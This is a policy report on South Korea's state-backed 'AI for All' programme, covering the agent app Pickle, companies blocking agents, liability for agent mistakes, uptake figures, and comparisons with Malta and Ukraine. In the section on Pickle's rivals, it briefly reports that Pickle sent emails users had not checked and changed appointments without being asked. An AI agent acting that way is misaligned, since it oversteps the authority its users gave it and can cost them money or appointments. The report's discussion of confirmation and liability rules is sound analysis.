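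Pickle is an agent that arrived before such rules. It visits websites through a browser on its own computers, using accounts the user has linked (안, 2026, *에이전트가 예약하고 결제...기록은 남는다*). It also phones businesses and customer-service centres. Several large companies have responded by blocking it. The table draws on 서 (2026), *"피클, 가입자 본인 확인과 권한 위임 범위 파악 어려워"*, 유 (2026), *소비자는 편한데, 기업은 난색···'AI 에이전트'에 빗장거는 이유*, and 현 (2026), *AI 에이전트로 티켓·체험단 선점?…형평성 논란에 플랫폼 '빗장'*.

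| Company | Restriction | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Korail, the national railway company | Blocks Pickle and other automated programs from booking tickets | Other passengers' chance of a seat; load on the system |
| SK Telecom, KT and LG Uplus | Restrict customer-service enquiries made by agents | Hard to verify the subscriber and the agent's authority; unclear responsibility |
| Naver | Restricts such enquiries; since 2 December, also limits the linking of accounts to Pickle | User protection and stable service |
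| Musinsa | Stops agents applying for product trials, with a check for bots | Fairness between users |
| Coupang, the online shop | Admits only agents it has approved in advance | User protection and stable service |

Pickle has also stopped reading and answering KakaoTalk messages, although Kakao did not itself block it.

The telecom companies' reasons concern three separate problems of identity, consent and responsibility. Call centres often identify customers by asking for details such as a date of birth, which an AI agent can recite whether it works for the customer or for a thief. Even if the agent does work for the customer, the call centre cannot tell whether the customer told it to ask about a bill or to cancel the contract. If the agent cancels the wrong line, the customer, the agent's developer and the telecom company can all blame one another.

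Korail's main objection is that an agent can check for cancelled seats every few seconds all night. Better identity checks would not solve this, because if thousands of genuine passengers used agents, people who book by hand would still rarely get a seat on a busy train. Korail would need a queue, a lottery or a limit on how often each passenger can search.

The companies also have commercial reasons. Naver and Kakao have announced their own agents and worry that other companies' agents will weaken their contact with users and their access to data, according to 현 (2026), in *AI 에이전트에 흔들리는 플랫폼 생태계…'데이터 접근권' 약화 우려*. SK Telecom and KT are about to compete with Pickle through AI for All. The companies' concerns about identity may still be valid, but their commercial interests are a good reason not to let them decide alone which agents are safe.

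The restrictions are also awkward for AI for All itself. SK Telecom is developing a phone-call agent, yet its own customer-service centre restricts calls from agents. If other businesses adopted the same policy, the agent's most distinctive function would be of little use. KT is connecting its AI to Musinsa, which has just excluded agents from its product trials. NIPA wants agents to book KTX tickets in 2027, but the railway has blocked Pickle.

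Korail could solve NIPA's problem by giving the three operators an official connection. That would be safer than letting agents imitate a passenger in a browser, because Korail could limit the number of requests and see which agent made each one. But if only the three operators could use it, the state would be giving them an advantage unrelated to the quality of their agents. Korail should publish conditions for access that any company, including Pickle, can meet. Coupang's system of advance approval could work similarly if its criteria were public.

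A shared system for proving permission would help with the telecom companies' concerns. An identity service such as PASS could confirm who the user is and issue a digital permit saying, for example, that this agent may ask about this phone bill until six o'clock. The call centre would check the permit before answering, and both companies would keep a copy. This would limit what an agent could do and leave evidence if it went beyond those limits, but it would not stop someone who had taken over the user's phone and passcode.

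The science ministry brought together AI, platform and telecom companies on 4 December. Pickle's chief executive, Park Chae-geun, acknowledged that the company had lacked channels for talking to the platforms, and promised to focus on safety. The government plans to expand the consultative body and look for ways to reduce legal uncertainty, according to Edaily's *박채근 피클 대표 "플랫폼과 소통 창구 부족했다"…정부, 협의체 확대* (2026).

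### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake?

South Korea has no settled rule for protecting users when an agent acts for them. A 2024 United Nations model law on automated contracts treats AI as a tool and attributes the legal effects of its actions to the user. The model law is a template that countries can adopt and is not binding by itself. Under its approach, a passenger whose agent booked the wrong day would normally have a valid contract with the railway and would have to seek compensation from the company that provided the agent.

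This is fair to the railway, which could not have known about the mistake, but it can leave the passenger in a weak position. Choi Kyoung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, says the model law leaves consumer protection and fair trading to individual countries. Without special rules, the passenger may have to prove that the agent's operator was at fault, even though the operator holds the records and understands the system. Someone whose data leaks is in a stronger legal position, because if a company breaks the Personal Information Protection Act and someone suffers a loss, the company has to prove that it was not at fault.

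The Korea Media Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and online services, is working on a law that would narrow this difference. Kwon Eun-jung, a law professor at Gachon University who leads the commission's study group, presented the outline on 30 November. Agents would have to stay within the authority the user gave them, ask before important actions, keep records and stop immediately when told to. If an agent acted without confirmation and caused harm, the law would presume the provider was at fault, according to 서 (2026), in *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽⋯챗봇 과몰입 막고 에이전트 통제권 보장*.

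The outline would also forbid providers from distorting an AI's results for their own or another company's benefit. This rule would matter for AI for All if the operators earn commissions on what their agents recommend.

Presuming fault is a good rule for unapproved actions because the operator can easily ask for confirmation and prove that it did. The rule would not help a user who confirmed something because the agent had described it wrongly, or who relied on bad tax advice. Kim Ha-na, a lawyer who spoke at the same event, wanted to go further by requiring companies to keep records of conversations and show them to users, and by moving the burden of proof to companies more generally.

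Companies were more cautious. Ko Eun-seop, a lawyer at the AI company Wrtn Technologies, preferred to start with voluntary rules and legislate where they proved insufficient. Han Seung-hye of the Korea Internet Corporations Association warned that a service company could be held responsible for technical features it has no power to change. This is a real concern for KT and Kakao, which will partly use other companies' models. But users cannot be expected to find out whether the model, the app or an outside agent caused a mistake, so the operator should compensate them first and then recover the money from whichever company was responsible. Insurance, also raised in the discussion of Pickle, could cover losses that a small developer was unable to pay.

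None of this will be law by 15 December. Shin Hye-jin, a prosecutor at the event, expected ministries to take years just to agree among themselves.

State backing probably makes little legal difference, because the companies run the services and deal with the users. The State Compensation Act requires the state to pay when an official, or a private party entrusted with public duties, unlawfully causes harm, whether intentionally or negligently. Booking a restaurant is not a public duty, so a mistake there would be the operator's responsibility. If Government24 issued a certificate containing an error, the state would be the more likely defendant.

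A benefit agent falls in between. If it wrongly told a family that they did not qualify for a benefit, the family could argue that the operator was doing the state's work, but a court may not accept a subsidy and a brand as enough proof.

Fairness is a stronger reason than law for the state to accept some responsibility, because many people will trust an answer more if the government backs the service. The ministry could use its agreements with the operators to require compensation for unapproved actions without waiting for a new law. It could also work with the welfare ministry to let people apply late for a benefit if they can show that one of the services gave them a wrong answer. This would cost the state little more than a right answer would have.

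## Will people choose these services over their rivals?

Many people will probably try the services, because Kakao and SK Telecom can offer them to tens of millions of existing customers. Getting people to come back will be harder. ChatGPT's app alone has about 19 million monthly users in South Korea, and the agent app Pickle already does some of the things the three operators have only promised.

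### The targets and the operators' existing reach

The programme aims for at least 10 million monthly active users, as 박 reported, and each of the three consortia aims for 5 million by December. Their targets add up to 15 million, but someone who tries both Dr. TalkTalk and A.dot All counts twice. The ministry will need to remove these duplicates to know whether the programme has reached 10 million people.

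A launch on 15 December leaves only 17 days to reach five million users before the month ends. That is more than twice as many users as Anthropic's Claude app had in South Korea in October, so a new app from an unknown company would have almost no chance. Kakao's task is much easier because KakaoTalk has 49 million users, according to 박 (2026) in *SKT '수요'·KT '이음'·카카오 '편리'…모두의 AI 개발 시동*, and only about one in ten of them would need to open Dr. TalkTalk once.

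The size of SK Telecom's existing audience is less clear. The company says that its assistant, A., has 10 million monthly users. But Mobile Index, which tracks app use, put the A. app at about 1.07 million in October, 42.5 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to 이 (2026), in *챗GPT, 한국서 1800만명 넘게 쓴다…이용시간도 2배 급증*. SK Telecom may also be counting people who use A.'s functions inside its other apps, which would explain much of the difference. If the lower figure is closer to the number who deliberately open the assistant, A.dot All will start with far fewer than 10 million users.

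If SK Telecom moves A.'s users over automatically, the name change will also inflate the user count. By the company's figures, those users alone could bring the whole programme to its target of 10 million on the first day, without any more people using AI.

To measure new demand, the ministry could ask SK Telecom how many A.dot All users had not opened A. in the previous three months. It could also ask all three operators how many people come back. Kim Ji-hoon of SK Telecom told 서 in September that there were many ways to get people to use a service once, but bringing them back within a week was much harder. He considered the share of tasks the AI completes more important than monthly users. His colleague Yoo Kyung-sang wrote in August that the programme should be judged by the number of completed tasks, not conversations (안, 2026, *SKT AI CIC장 "모두의 AI, 대화 아닌 '완료된 일'로 평가돼야*). This measure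 would suit SK Telecom, which is unlikely to beat KakaoTalk on reach, but it is also the right one for an agent.

Outsiders will find it hard to check any of these numbers. Mobile Index's chatbot figures cover Android and iPhone apps but not websites. They would miss someone who phones A.dot All or uses EeumCube on Danawa's website, and would count someone who opens Dr. TalkTalk as a KakaoTalk user. So the public will depend mostly on the companies' own figures, unless the ministry has them audited.

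### How far ahead is ChatGPT?

The table gives Mobile Index's estimates for October, as 이 reported them.

| App | Monthly users in South Korea | Change from October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 18.76 million | up 43.8% |
| Claude | about 2.1 million | about 15 times as many |
| A. (SK Telecom) | about 1.07 million | down 42.5% |
| Perplexity, an AI search service | about 570,000 | down 30.9% |

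이 gave no figure for Google's Gemini. Mobile Index probably undercounts it anyway, because people can also use Gemini through the main Google app.

These are estimates, and another company's are quite different. WiseApp put ChatGPT at 24.7 million monthly users in September, according to ZDNet Korea's *생성형 AI 앱 순위 공개, 챗GPT 2470만 명보다 놀라운 건 사용시간 64% 폭증* (2026), while Mobile Index put it at about 18 million. Comparing apps within one company's figures is safer than mixing the two.

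The average ChatGPT user also spent more time in the app, 163 minutes in October compared with 110 a year earlier. About 91 per cent of people who used any of the AI apps Mobile Index tracks used ChatGPT. Someone with a year of conversations there has a reason to stay that has little to do with price or model quality.

But AI for All can succeed without replacing ChatGPT. People may use both, as they seem to do with ChatGPT and Naver, South Korea's main search company. In October about 91 per cent of ChatGPT's app users also used Naver's app, according to 정 (2026), in *[IT돋보기] "韓 챗GPT 이용자 10명 중 9명은 네이버도 함께 이용*.

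That figure is less striking given how many people use Naver's app. Since 36.4 per cent of its users also used ChatGPT, the app must have had about 47 million users, or roughly nine in ten residents. ChatGPT users were therefore about as likely as anyone else to have opened Naver during the month. The overlap shows that they have not abandoned Naver, but they could still be using it less often.

SK Telecom seems to be planning for this kind of coexistence. Kim Ji-hoon told 김 that the company did not intend to compete with global companies on the same terms and would focus on what Koreans found lacking in existing AI services. That makes sense for an agent that phones clinics, but it will help less with the general-purpose chatbots that make up most of the December launch.

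### Pickle's first six weeks

Pickle's growth shows that many Koreans want an agent. The app, which Korean founders developed at a Silicon Valley start-up, had more than 400,000 monthly users just over 40 days after its beta began in October. On 29 November it was the most popular free app in Apple's Korean App Store. Nam attributed much of its popularity to its ability to do things by phone as well as through websites.

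When Pickle calls a restaurant, it begins by saying it is an AI assistant. Without that introduction, the person answering could mistake it for a human customer, according to the Electronic Times' *“AI 비서인데요”…모두의 AI 출시 전 등장한 에이전트 피클* (2026).

Pickle had 577,000 monthly users by the end of November, according to Mobile Index data reported in *챗GPT·클로드 위협하는 '피클'···한 달 새 설치 19배 폭증, 제미나이 추월* (김, 2026). It had 548,327 new installs that month, more than Gemini. Installs for October and November also add up to about 577,000. Almost everyone who had the app had installed it in November, and so counted as active that month. The monthly figure is therefore little evidence of how many people will keep using it.

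The weekly figures in 박서린 (2026), *AI 비서 '피클' 이용자 급증…네이버·카카오, 어디까지 문 열까*, are more useful. From 16 to 22 November, Pickle had 286,996 users and 139,504 new installs, so at least 147,000 of the week's users had installed it earlier. That is more than 60 per cent of everyone who had installed it by 15 November, a good result for an app that makes mistakes and that several companies block. But most of those people had installed it within the previous fortnight, so the novelty had had little time to wear off.

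박서린 also asked the app for a cleansing balm from an official seller. Pickle found it for 19,000 won on Naver and 22,500 won on Musinsa, then showed a payment screen. The purchase took about 20 minutes, and most people could probably have bought the balm faster themselves. An agent is more useful for tasks people dislike, such as waiting on hold, or tasks it can work on while they do something else.

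The table compares Pickle's tasks with the operators' plans. The details about Pickle come from Nam, 박서린, 이데일리's *[단독] "식당 전화부터 KTX 예매까지 AI가 척척"…‘피클’ 40일 만에 40만명 돌풍* (2026), and 유 (2026), *전화부터 쇼핑·예약까지 대신한다···AI 비서 앱 '피클' 주목*.

| Task | Pickle | AI for All |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant bookings | Phones the restaurant | SK Telecom is developing this, with no firm date |
| Train tickets | Offered KTX booking; Korail now blocks it | KTX booking planned for 2027 |
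| Shopping | Compares shops and places the order | KT plans to compare products on partners' sites |
| Customer-service calls | Could ring a phone company to change a plan; the big three now restrict such calls | SK Telecom plans calls to shops, clinics and government offices |
| Public services | Can link to Government24 | Certificates, benefit advice and applications planned, with official connections |
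| Ways to use it | App | Phone, text, KakaoTalk, websites and television, as well as apps |

Pickle is ahead on everyday errands. AI for All's clearest advantage is that it should reach people who will never install an agent app. If ministries open official connections to public services in time, AI for All should also be more dependable for those services than an agent that works through a user's own account.

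The operators may also gain from Pickle's mistakes. It has sent emails that users had not checked and changed appointments without being asked. Some people who like the idea of an agent may prefer one from a company they already know. But they will probably have to wait for the phone-call feature that made Pickle popular.

More competition is coming. Naver aims to release an agent app this year, starting with its search, shopping and local business listings. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the United States in September and has since extended it to Japan, Singapore and other Asian countries. By the time the three operators add their specialised agents in 2027, people may already have a favourite.

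### Would eight in ten SK Telecom customers use it?

SK Telecom surveyed 1,064 of its own subscribers about AI for All, and 84.6 per cent said they intended to use the service after its launch. 홍 (2026) reported the results on 26 November in *SKT ‘모두의AI’ 기대감 높다...가입자 10명 중 8명 "이용 의향*. The 84.6 per cent is made up of only 24.3 per cent who "actively" wanted to try the service and 60.3 per cent who would like to use it "if there is a chance".

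홍 did not report when SK Telecom carried out the survey or how it chose respondents. The respondents seem unusually well informed, since 80.4 per cent had heard of AI for All and 27.3 per cent said they knew specifically what it involved. People who follow news about AI may have been more likely to answer. SK Telecom also has an interest in a good result.

Saying yes to a free service in a survey is easy, but using it requires remembering that it exists, finding the number or the app, and choosing it over ChatGPT when a question comes up. A person can answer honestly and still never use the service. A better question would describe a recent task, such as finding a doctor, and ask which service the person would use for it next time.

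SK Telecom's experience with A., its existing free AI assistant, is a better starting point for a forecast than what people say about a product they have not seen. Mobile Index counts only about one user of the A. app for every 21 of the company's mobile lines. If each of those 22.5 million lines were one person, 84.6 per cent would be 19 million people, slightly more than use ChatGPT's app. The 24.3 per cent who actively want to try the new service would be about 5.5 million, close to the consortium's December target. The new service may do better than A., because people can phone it and the government will promote it.

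Asked what mattered most in choosing an AI service, 31.8 per cent of respondents picked accuracy and quality, and 30.6 per cent picked convenience and links with other services. The most popular use was everyday activities such as shopping, entertainment and travel, at 31.1 per cent, followed by public services at 23.6 per cent and care and health at 20 per cent. Among teenagers, 56 per cent chose everyday activities, while people in their fifties had relatively high hopes for public services.

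Public services are the programme's strongest justification, but most respondents want it for something else. Few people apply for benefits every week, so a public-service agent may have a modest number of monthly users even if it helps everyone who needs it. An operator that wants to reach 5 million users therefore has more reason to improve shopping features than public services.

### Does the programme crowd out private services?

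Some Korean critics worry that the free services will take customers from companies without state support, while the opposition politician Ahn Cheol-soo expected people to ignore a government-backed AI app. These criticisms conflict, because a service that few people use cannot take many customers from its rivals. It could still waste money and discourage investors.

AI for All will probably do limited direct damage to Korean companies in the market for general-purpose chatbots. ChatGPT dominates that market, so most of the users whom the programme could attract already use a foreign service. Smaller Korean chatbot companies are more exposed, especially if they charge for functions that the operators must offer for free.

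Agents are a more serious case because a start-up, Pickle, has already found customers. In the 3 December column *'모두의 AI' 무료라지만···정부 지원 이후가 더 큰 숙제*, 유 (2026) observed that Pickle had confirmed the demand before AI for All reached the market. For consumer agents, this weakens policy chief Kim Yong-beom's argument that the state had to go first because companies were waiting for certain demand.

His argument still holds for public services, where a start-up cannot make a ministry accept applications from an agent. The government can also reply that not all the support goes to three large companies, because the 2027 budget proposal included 50 billion won for adding outside developers' agents to the services. That money would help a small company that wants to work through Kakao or SK Telecom, but it would do much less for one like Pickle that wants its own relationship with users.

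If Pickle stops growing after 15 December, early figures will not show whether the cause is the free services, companies blocking Pickle, or the end of the initial excitement. Better evidence would come from asking people who leave Pickle what they use instead, and seeing whether investors keep funding Korean agent companies outside the programme.

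## Is South Korea's programme a model for other governments?

As of 6 December 2026, no foreign government appears to have proposed copying AI for All. Journalists, investors and analysts abroad have written about it with some excitement, but the services have not opened, so they were judging only the plan.

### The reaction abroad

Much of the reaction came in early September, just after the science ministry chose the operators. Han (2026), in *Can AI be a public utility?*, collected it for The Korea Times but quoted no foreign official. The Wall Street Journal had called the programme the first big attempt by a state to provide generative AI like a utility. Luis Felipe Gutman of the investment firm OW Ventures compared it to water and electricity. Pranab Baruah, an AI policy expert, called it "essentially an industrial policy" because of the minimum shares for Korean models. A Reddit post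 about the plan drew more than 13,000 upvotes, along with doubts about privacy and whether unlimited use could last.

Baruah's description fits better than the comparison with a utility. A water company has to keep supplying its customers, usually at a price the state controls. The Korean government has not decided what its services will cost next year. The Next Web reported in July that the programme would run through 2030, but the National Assembly approves its funding one year at a time.

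The Next Web also called South Korea the first G20 nation to give all its citizens free AI. Haggard wrote in September that no other country had attempted anything close, which is true of the programme's scale and its reliance on domestic models. But Malta had begun offering its whole population a free year of a paid chatbot four months earlier.

Haggard's main reservation is that South Korea still has to build the capacity to evaluate how AI affects hiring, credit and public services. Without such evaluation, governments thinking of copying the programme will learn how many people opened the services but not whether their lives improved.

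The most developed foreign criticism is Eric Hal Schwartz's TechRadar opinion piece, *‘Other governments will be watching this closely’*. Schwartz argued that a state-funded general chatbot commits taxpayers to an endless race against OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whereas an assistant that finds the right benefit and helps with the form is worth public money. He advised other governments to "copy the principle before they copy the product". John Park of the start-up AGI, Inc. similarly told him that AI should become part of the cost of public services, like a website or a call centre.

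Schwartz also quoted Nik Kairinos, whose company RAIDS AI sells testing for AI services. Kairinos asked who would be accountable for harm caused by a publicly provided agent, which is a good question. South Koreans can choose among three providers, so his other complaint, that citizens will not have chosen their provider, is wrong there, though it would be fair in a country that appointed only one.

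International bodies have said less about the programme. The OECD's *Assessment and recommendations*, part of a review of Korea's digital government, covers data sharing, AI in government and services offered to people before they ask. It predates the July call for bids, so it does not evaluate AI for All.

### Malta buys access to American chatbots

Malta's programme is also called AI for All, or AI għal Kulħadd in Maltese. It began on 16 May 2026 and is open to citizens and residents aged 14 and over. Participants take a free online course of about two hours, then choose a year of either ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal with the Copilot assistant, according to the Government of Malta's *Malta first in the world* (2026). The University of Malta developed the course with the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, which runs the programme.

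Participants need a government digital identity (eID). Under the terms in the Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *AI for All (AI għal Kulħadd)*, the subscription is free for 12 months from activation, and the authority does not have to renew it.

Kenneth Brincat, who heads the authority, said Malta's subscription was an incentive for people to learn how to use AI responsibly. Access was less of a concern, since about 46.5 per cent of the population already used generative AI, behind only Denmark and Estonia, according to GovInsider's *Malta gave every citizen AI. Now what?*. Before the national launch, the authority had also trained older people to sit with others in their parishes and take them through the course. This is close to the "AI last mile" that KT has promised but not yet described in detail.

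More than 29,000 people registered for Malta's programme and started it in the first seven weeks (The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026)). By early November, about 50,000 had applied and 32,000 had finished (Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*). If both reports' figures were counted the same way, new registrations fell from about 4,100 a week to about 1,200. NDTV gives Malta's population as about 574,250, so about 5.6 per cent of residents had finished, and a slightly higher share of those old enough to take part.

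That is a decent result for an offer that requires people to take a course. It also shows that many people can leave an offer open to everyone unused, even when the reward is a subscription worth about €240 a year, according to Expatax's *Malta Offers Eligible Residents a Free Year of ChatGPT Plus*. The figures do not show how many people went on to use the chatbot, or whether the course made them better at spotting its mistakes.

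The public does not know what Malta pays. Illum reported that the economy minister, Silvio Schembri, refused to publish the agreement with OpenAI because it contained commercially sensitive information, but offered to show it in confidence to the opposition member who had asked. At the retail price, 32,000 subscriptions would cost about €7.7 million. Malta probably negotiated a discount, because it was buying in bulk and giving OpenAI a national showcase.

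Buying subscriptions was quick. The government launched the plan seven months after announcing it in October 2025, without training a model or leasing a processor. But the first subscriptions start to run out in May 2027, and Brincat told GovInsider that funding for a second year was undecided. If the government doesn't renew them, people who have come to rely on ChatGPT Plus will have to pay for it or go back to the free version. OpenAI benefits whether the government renews the subscriptions or users start paying for their own.

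George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, said in the launch announcement that he hoped others would follow Malta (OpenAI, 2026). The company already works with Estonia and Greece on their education systems. Malaysia has a narrower offer of 100,000 free AI subscriptions for people aged 18 to 30, according to The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026).

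South Korea could hardly afford Malta's approach at retail prices. ChatGPT Plus for all 52 million residents, at 29,000 won a month each, would cost about 18 trillion won a year, more than 70 times the budget proposed for AI for All in 2027.

### Ukraine built a state agent

Diia.AI is an assistant inside Diia, the Ukrainian government's portal and app for public services, which has about 23 million users. A user can type "Give me an income certificate" and receive the document in their Diia account and by email.

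Ukraine's government owns its Diia.AI service but not the model behind it. Digital State's *World’s first national AI assistant?*, an early government report, describes Diia.AI as running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in Google's cloud. When it started on the Diia portal, it offered one document, the income certificate, and answered questions about other services. On 14 May 2026 the government added the agent to the mobile app, where people could get residence certificates and pay fines in the chat, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026).

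Digital State's early count was more than 35,000 users and 1,000 documents. By March 2026 there were over 200,000 users and 6,000 certificates (RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*). Both times, the agent had issued only about three documents for every hundred users. Many people may have wanted only information, but others must have wanted a document that the agent could not yet issue.

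The app did much better. Three million people used its agent to generate records and pay fines in the first month, according to ministry figures reported in EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month*. That is about one in eight Diia users. The agent launched with only three functions: residence records for adults, residence records for children, and traffic fines. The ministry describes the fine payments as "event-driven", which suggests that a new fine can start the exchange, so some of the 3 million may not have sought out an AI.

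Even with that reservation, this is the most useful foreign evidence for the Korean operators. People used an agent in large numbers when the government put it in an app they already had and had it handle chores they could not avoid. This supports Kakao's decision to build on KakaoTalk, and it suggests that a few working certificates on 15 December would matter more than a long list of planned functions.

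Ukraine also plans to notify people about benefits, as South Korea wants to do. Diia is to use facts already in state registers, such as whether someone is a student, to suggest programmes and payments they are entitled to. The ministry plans to launch the first such service by the end of 2026, according to InternetUA's *"Дія" почне сама пропонувати потрібні державні послуги для громадян* (2026).

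Other countries have started with assistants that mainly answer questions. TechRadar noted that Britain added GOV.UK Chat to its government app in May and that more than 60 Singaporean agencies use a shared system called VICA.

### The three approaches compared

| | Malta | Ukraine | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Buys subscriptions from foreign companies | Runs its own agent on a foreign model | Supports three rival private services |
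| Who is covered | Citizens and residents aged 14 and over with an eID | Diia users, about 23 million | Everyone, though the position of foreign residents is unclear |
| What people get | A course, then a year of ChatGPT Plus or Copilot | Answers about services, some certificates, payment of fines | A chatbot and a public-service agent, with more agents later |
| Public cost | Secret | No public figure known | 512 processors lent in 2026; 250 billion won proposed for 2027 |
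| Model supplier | OpenAI or Microsoft | Google | Mainly Korean companies |
| Measured result | About 32,000 people finished the course by November | 3 million people used the app's agent in its first month | None before the launch |

The results are hard to compare, because finishing a two-hour course takes far more effort than paying a fine. The choice between the approaches depends more on what a government wants than on these results. Malta's approach suits a country whose main worry is that people use AI badly, and Ukraine's suits one that wants to spare people paperwork. South Korea's is the most complicated of the three, which makes sense mainly for a government that also wants domestic AI companies.

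### What South Korea already had

OpenAI's *AI in South Korea* (2025) praised the country's technology companies, digital infrastructure and talent, and concluded that it had "all the foundations" of an AI power. The list is fair, though OpenAI had a commercial reason to praise the country. AI for All could go from a call for bids to a launch date in five months because much of what it needed already existed.

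Other governments could copy the programme without having their own AI models, which are the least necessary part of it and the one they most often lack. AI for All requires Korean models to handle at least 80 per cent of use, as PYMNTS's *South Korea Turns AI Into a Public Utility* pointed out, and few countries could meet such a rule. A government can drop the requirement and rent a model, as Ukraine does, or download an open-weight one. The Korean models K-EXAONE 2.0 and A.X K2 and some of their Chinese rivals are free for anyone to use and change. The country would still depend on foreign developers for improvements, but they could not switch off a copy running on its own computers.

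Language is a harder problem. Chinese open-weight models score within a few points of A.X K2 on tests of Korean, but Korean has tens of millions of speakers and a lot of text online. A model may do much worse in a language with few speakers. A small country would get more from paying people to write a few thousand test questions in its language, including some about its public benefits, than from training a model from scratch.

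Few countries have a domestic messenger as widely used as KakaoTalk. A government could use a popular foreign messenger, but its owner could change the terms or refuse to carry the service. Phone calls and texts are safer and also reach people without smartphones. SK Telecom's phone line may therefore be the most useful of the three Korean services for a poorer country to study. A similar service there would have to be free to call, and its AI would have to understand local accents over a bad connection.

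Digital identity and online records are much harder to replace, because no AI company sells them. Before an agent can issue a certificate, the state needs a reliable register, a way to check who is asking, and offices that accept an electronic document. South Korea had Government24 and PASS, Ukraine had Diia, and even Malta's course requires an eID. A country without these could start with an assistant that only gives information, and have post office or clinic staff check identities in person for anything more. It should put most of its money into the registers, which would be useful even if the AI proved disappointing.

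A country without money for processors can avoid buying them, especially if it leaves out the general chatbot. Suppose a country of 5 million people offers only a public-service agent, and each person uses it ten times a year. If each task requires 5,000 tokens of output and peak demand is three times the average, the model has to generate about 24,000 tokens a second. About 20 of Nvidia's B200 processors could do this at a third of the top speed the company has announced, and 40 should leave room for processing input text. At the price in South Korea's 2027 budget, 40 would cost about 3.4 billion won a year, or roughly $2.4 million. Connecting the agent to old government systems would probably cost more than that.

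Competition between operators may be the hardest feature for a small country to copy. South Korea received six bids from capable companies. A country with one dominant phone company might get only one serious bid, and if three services shared a few million people, each would have little money for improvements. A short contract with one company would keep some competitive pressure if the government owned the connections and could change supplier.

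Small countries could also share tests, course material and contract terms. They could do this through the Digital Forum of Small States, which includes Malta and is hosted by Singapore's media and technology regulator. Malta's contract is secret, so the next small country to negotiate with OpenAI can't use it to judge what a fair price is.

### Should the public own the AI?

A government could also own the AI instead of subsidising companies to provide it. In June 2025, South Korea's new government planned something closer to this. It would lead development itself and release the result as open source.

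One argument for public ownership is that if support for AI for All ended in 2028, SK Telecom, KT and Kakao would keep their apps and users, while the public would be left with little after several years of leased processors. A public owner would also have no need to sell advertising or take commissions. According to TechRadar, the science ministry expects the operators to develop ways to earn money, such as using prompt data (what people type). Park argued there that what people reveal when they apply for benefits should stay separate from advertising, profiling and model training, and that nobody should have to agree to those uses to get an essential service. A public owner could promise this more easily than a private operator because it wouldn't be counting on income from the data.

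However, a state body would have to hire scarce engineers on public salaries and keep up with models that improve every few months. A government that owned the country's main chatbot would also have some control over its answers about elections, protests and ministers. Citizens might suspect officials of reading their conversations, and officials in some countries would read them. An independent owner, such as a university or a body set up like a public broadcaster, would reduce these risks. Two public technology institutes and the national supercomputing centre in Switzerland took this approach when they released Apertus, an open language model, in 2025, though it would take much more work to turn a model into a service that millions of people use.

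A government doesn't have to own the whole system. The case for ownership is strongest for the public-service agent and its connections to official records, because the state is already responsible for the outcome and companies have little profit to gain. It is weakest for the general chatbot, which people can get elsewhere. Ukraine does roughly this, running a public service on a rented model. It also wants more control over the underlying technology, and plans a national language model and its own computing centre with help from Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, according to *A year of AI-driven transformation* by Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation.

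For most governments, that division looks like a better starting point than the full Korean design. It costs less, and if the model supplier raises its price, the government can look for another without asking citizens to learn a new app.

### Lee's hope of exporting Korean AI

President Lee Jae-myung would prefer other countries to buy AI from South Korea. At the Cabinet meeting on 1 December, he spoke hopefully of exports from building a "full stack" of AI, 최 reported. This means every layer, from chips and data centres to models and the services that run on them. Lee's strategy, according to Haggard, also includes making the country a testbed that adopts AI faster and more widely than any other. On that view, AI for All is partly a demonstration for foreign customers.

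The layers have very different prospects. South Korea already sells memory chips to the whole AI industry, and those sales don't depend on whether Koreans like Dr. TalkTalk. At the San Francisco summit in July, the presidential office announced semiconductor supply and production partnerships with American companies worth a combined $950 billion over five years, according to Haggard.

Korean AI chipmakers have more to gain. FuriosaAI and Rebellions could sell abroad more easily if they could point to a national service running on their chips, but the government is lending the operators Nvidia chips. Selling the models is also difficult because anyone can already download the best-known ones for free, so Korean companies would have to make money by adapting and running them for foreign customers.

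The consumer services would be the hardest part to adopt in other countries, because Dr. TalkTalk depends on KakaoTalk and the certificate function depends on Government24. Other governments might instead want the software that sits between consumer apps and government systems, such as Kakao's agent platform, and engineers who have connected agents to government systems before.

Some governments would welcome a supplier that was neither American nor Chinese, but they would have to rely on South Korea instead, and Lee warns Koreans about that kind of dependence. Open-weight models reduce it because the customer keeps a working copy. Korean companies are also well behind their competitors. OpenAI has its agreement with Malta, and Google can show other governments an agent that 3 million Ukrainians used in a month. To compete, Korean companies would have to offer a lower price, more local control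 or better experience with public-service agents. They have little of that experience so far. A cautious buyer would wait for figures on completed applications, and those figures are unlikely to be informative before the fuller agents arrive in 2027.
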